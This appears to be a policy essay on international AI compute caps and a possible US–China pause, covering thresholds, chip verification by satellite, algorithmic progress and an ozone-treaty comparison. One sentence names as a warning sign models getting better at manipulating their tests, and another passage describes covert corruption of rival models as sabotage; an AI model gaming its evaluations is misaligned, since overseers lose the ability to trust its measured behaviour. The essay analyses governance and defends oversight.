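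The idea of a cap on compute dates back to at least 2023, when a draft titled *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on chemical weapons. But supporters still disagree on how high the cap should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set an absolute limit on training. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the loosest limits are a thousand times higher than the strictest.

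### Warning signs and threats

Shlomit Wagman, former chair of a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, thinks a permanent speed limit is unrealistic. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she proposes that the two governments agree in advance on signs of danger and on which work they would slow or stop if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden jump in computing use.

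Negotiators can't discover where AI becomes uncontrollable, but they can choose an earlier point and write it down. This would partly solve the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced when they did not know the threshold. In Barrett's phrase, nature enforces an agreement about a known natural threshold. Crossing a negotiated line does not cause a disaster by itself, so governments would have to enforce an AI agreement.

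They might also disagree about whether a sign had appeared. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that could serve as signs: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. But METR found that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Rival governments would have more reason to choose the interpretation that suited them.

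Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear for its survival whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it, so it would disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

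Unlike the shared disaster in Tan's model, sabotage mainly hurts the state that races, so the threat of it can deter a state that would otherwise rush. But this deterrence works only if each side can detect the other's projects and damage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that if companies became good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes might be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

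### What inspectors can see

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of enforcing a compute limit into three parts: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two feasible. Inspectors could watch a declared data centre and, as a last resort, cut its power. New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

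Hidden chips are much harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Finding them from the outside depends on how many are in one place:

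| Chips at one site (H100 equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building this small | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like a hospital's | Seldom |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | No |

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

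Better technology is making it easier to monitor the sites that countries declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without relying on a processor both sides trust. This could help two governments that don't trust each other's equipment. But the paper does not cover undeclared chips, which are the ones a country would use to cheat.

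Limits on the best-known companies would also miss much of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of it, though their share may grow.

### Why compute limits wear out

Compute limits are useful only while dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

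Frontier models may already need less training compute than many people thought. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Two of the four proposals with absolute limits would have allowed all of these models, though both would have required a licence for training above 10²⁵ operations.

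Ten thousand H100s, about the smallest site that satellites can identify, could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under ten months at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. That would be enough for the final training of most of this year's Claude models, if the site's owners had Anthropic's algorithms and had already done the necessary experiments. If algorithms improved threefold over the next year, about 3,300 chips could do the same work in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. backslashN (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, saw this as a serious problem for Plan A, which assumes that companies can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors watch every large group of chips.

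This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Limits based on loss avoid part of the problem because they depend on how good the model is rather than how much compute it took. But inspectors could only measure the loss of models they knew about.

A pause can also become less stable even if nobody's algorithms improve. In Gan's model, the United States and China both stop, with China six months behind, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could advance. A secret Chinese project begun at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the American level, but one begun two years later would need only 5.7 months. Once this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries.

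| Conditions | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| **Basic example** | 18.9 months |
| **Both countries also do verified safety research** | 25.5 months |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It cannot begin |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Gan's numbers are illustrative. Limiting chip production, as two of the eight proposals would, should make a pause last longer. But Gan counted only the resources monitoring uses. If inspections also exposed military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman fear, the pause would be harder to sustain.

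### AI and ozone, feature by feature

| Feature | Ozone | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on the science** | Partial in 1987, strong from 1988 | Experts disagree widely about the risk |
| **Measurable threshold** | Found only after countries had crossed it | None known |
| **Producers** | A few chemical companies | A few leading developers and even fewer chipmakers, but many chip owners |
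| **Substitutes** | The same producers soon sold them | Existing and specialised AI can meet many needs, but can't replace a decisive lead |
| **Gain from acting alone** | Large for most industrial countries | Perhaps a few months of extra time |
| **Winner's advantage** | Almost none | Possibly decisive |
| **Trade lever** | Bans on trade in the chemicals | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
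| **Payments** | Small compared with the benefits | Would have to make up for a much larger loss |
| **Detecting cheating** | Air samples taken far away | Satellites for large sites, but no reliable way to find small ones |

An AI agreement would have one clear advantage over the ozone treaty, because very few companies can make the necessary equipment. Governments could stop the supply of new frontier chips by controlling a handful of factories. Most other conditions are less favourable than they were for ozone.

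Scientists disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about CFCs in 1987. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scientists settled the dispute over CFCs by flying instruments into the ozone hole, but no similar experiment can safely show what a superintelligence would do.

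A country also gains much less by acting alone on AI. Cutting CFCs would have brought the United States a net benefit even if no other country had joined in, whereas pausing AI development alone would delay the danger without removing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan estimates 12 months, because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

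The ozone treaty used trade restrictions to bring countries into an agreement that was open to all of them. Trade restrictions could also strongly encourage countries to join an AI agreement. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. But the United States is using chip controls to try to keep China behind whether or not it cooperates, which gives China no reason to join an agreement.

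Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using the controls as a bargaining tool. They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to sharply restrict trade unless China agrees to mutual limits. For this to work, the United States would have to be willing to lift the pressure in return, and so give up part of its lead.

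The threat is also losing credibility. In January 2026 the American government began considering licences for some advanced chips case by case, and a few weeks later it put a 25 per cent tariff on some of them, according to the policy institute CEPA. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, report that key technology is leaking to China and that American chips have helped Chinese developers catch up.

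The incentives to join would also have to be much larger. The ozone fund only had to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Scher and colleagues propose offering countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That offer might satisfy a country with no chance of winning the race, but it would be a poor exchange for one that expected to win and dominate the others.

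### The case for an agreement

The strongest argument for a deal is that only two governments have to act first. In Barrett's theory, two patient countries that can see what the other is doing can sustain full cooperation, while a hundred often can't. The United States and China both have a lot to lose from AI that nobody controls. They could start with large data centres, which satellites can already find, and new chips, which come from a few factories. Every year of delay leaves more chips to locate and lets people do more with each one.

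Extra time could also help safety research. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual pause because they can keep doing safety research without falling behind each other. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so each country needs a reason to expect the other to stop.

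### The case against

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" under present conditions. Many of the largest AI companies are based in the United States, which can regulate them itself and so has little reason to accept foreign limits. China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential models and training methods. Many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. International organisations have no power to enforce a deal, and regulators depend on companies for much of what they know.

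Tools that record chip use without exposing secrets might answer part of China's objection, but they can't give the United States a reason to want a deal. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis. Countries agreed quickly on the Chernobyl treaties, which suggests that preparing an AI agreement before a crisis is worthwhile. But those treaties required little of countries, and a crisis might not make a burdensome limit on AI any easier to accept.

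Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* and Semafor report that critics have dismissed warnings about self-improving AI and the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If the critics are right, a ban lasting decades would be a terrible mistake. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, but this will not persuade somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million. Wagman's plan is a better answer to that person, because nobody has to slow down unless the warning signs appear.

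One objection to an AI agreement is that China or the United States would cheat. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants only to make cheating not worth the risk. That depends on how much a country could gain. Suppose it gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if it is caught. Inspectors then need just over a one-in-three chance of catching it to deter it. If success would bring lasting dominance worth 1,000 and the penalty stayed the same, they would need a chance above 98 per cent. Imperfect inspections could therefore protect a limit on ordinary commercial AI, but might not protect a ban on AI that each side believes would let it rule the other.

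**The leading companies would gain.** Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic proposed a pause days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but who benefits depends on the type of limit. An equal slowdown keeps the leader ahead, but if everyone has to stop at the same level of capability, the leader stops first and the others can catch up. A shared capability ceiling is therefore fairer to followers and harder for a leader to accept. The same is true of countries, so China would prefer a ceiling, which is also the type of limit most likely to alarm Washington.

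**One objection is that governments would gain too much power**, since they would track chips, approve training and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but otherwise the surveillance would expand government power without preventing that greater concentration.

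**Delaying AI would also delay its benefits.** Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year. A two-year delay would then mean 40 million more deaths, or 0.5 per cent of the eight billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. A 20-year ban would have to reduce that risk by more than five points. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent could therefore support Amodei's extra year or two and reasonably reject the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty.
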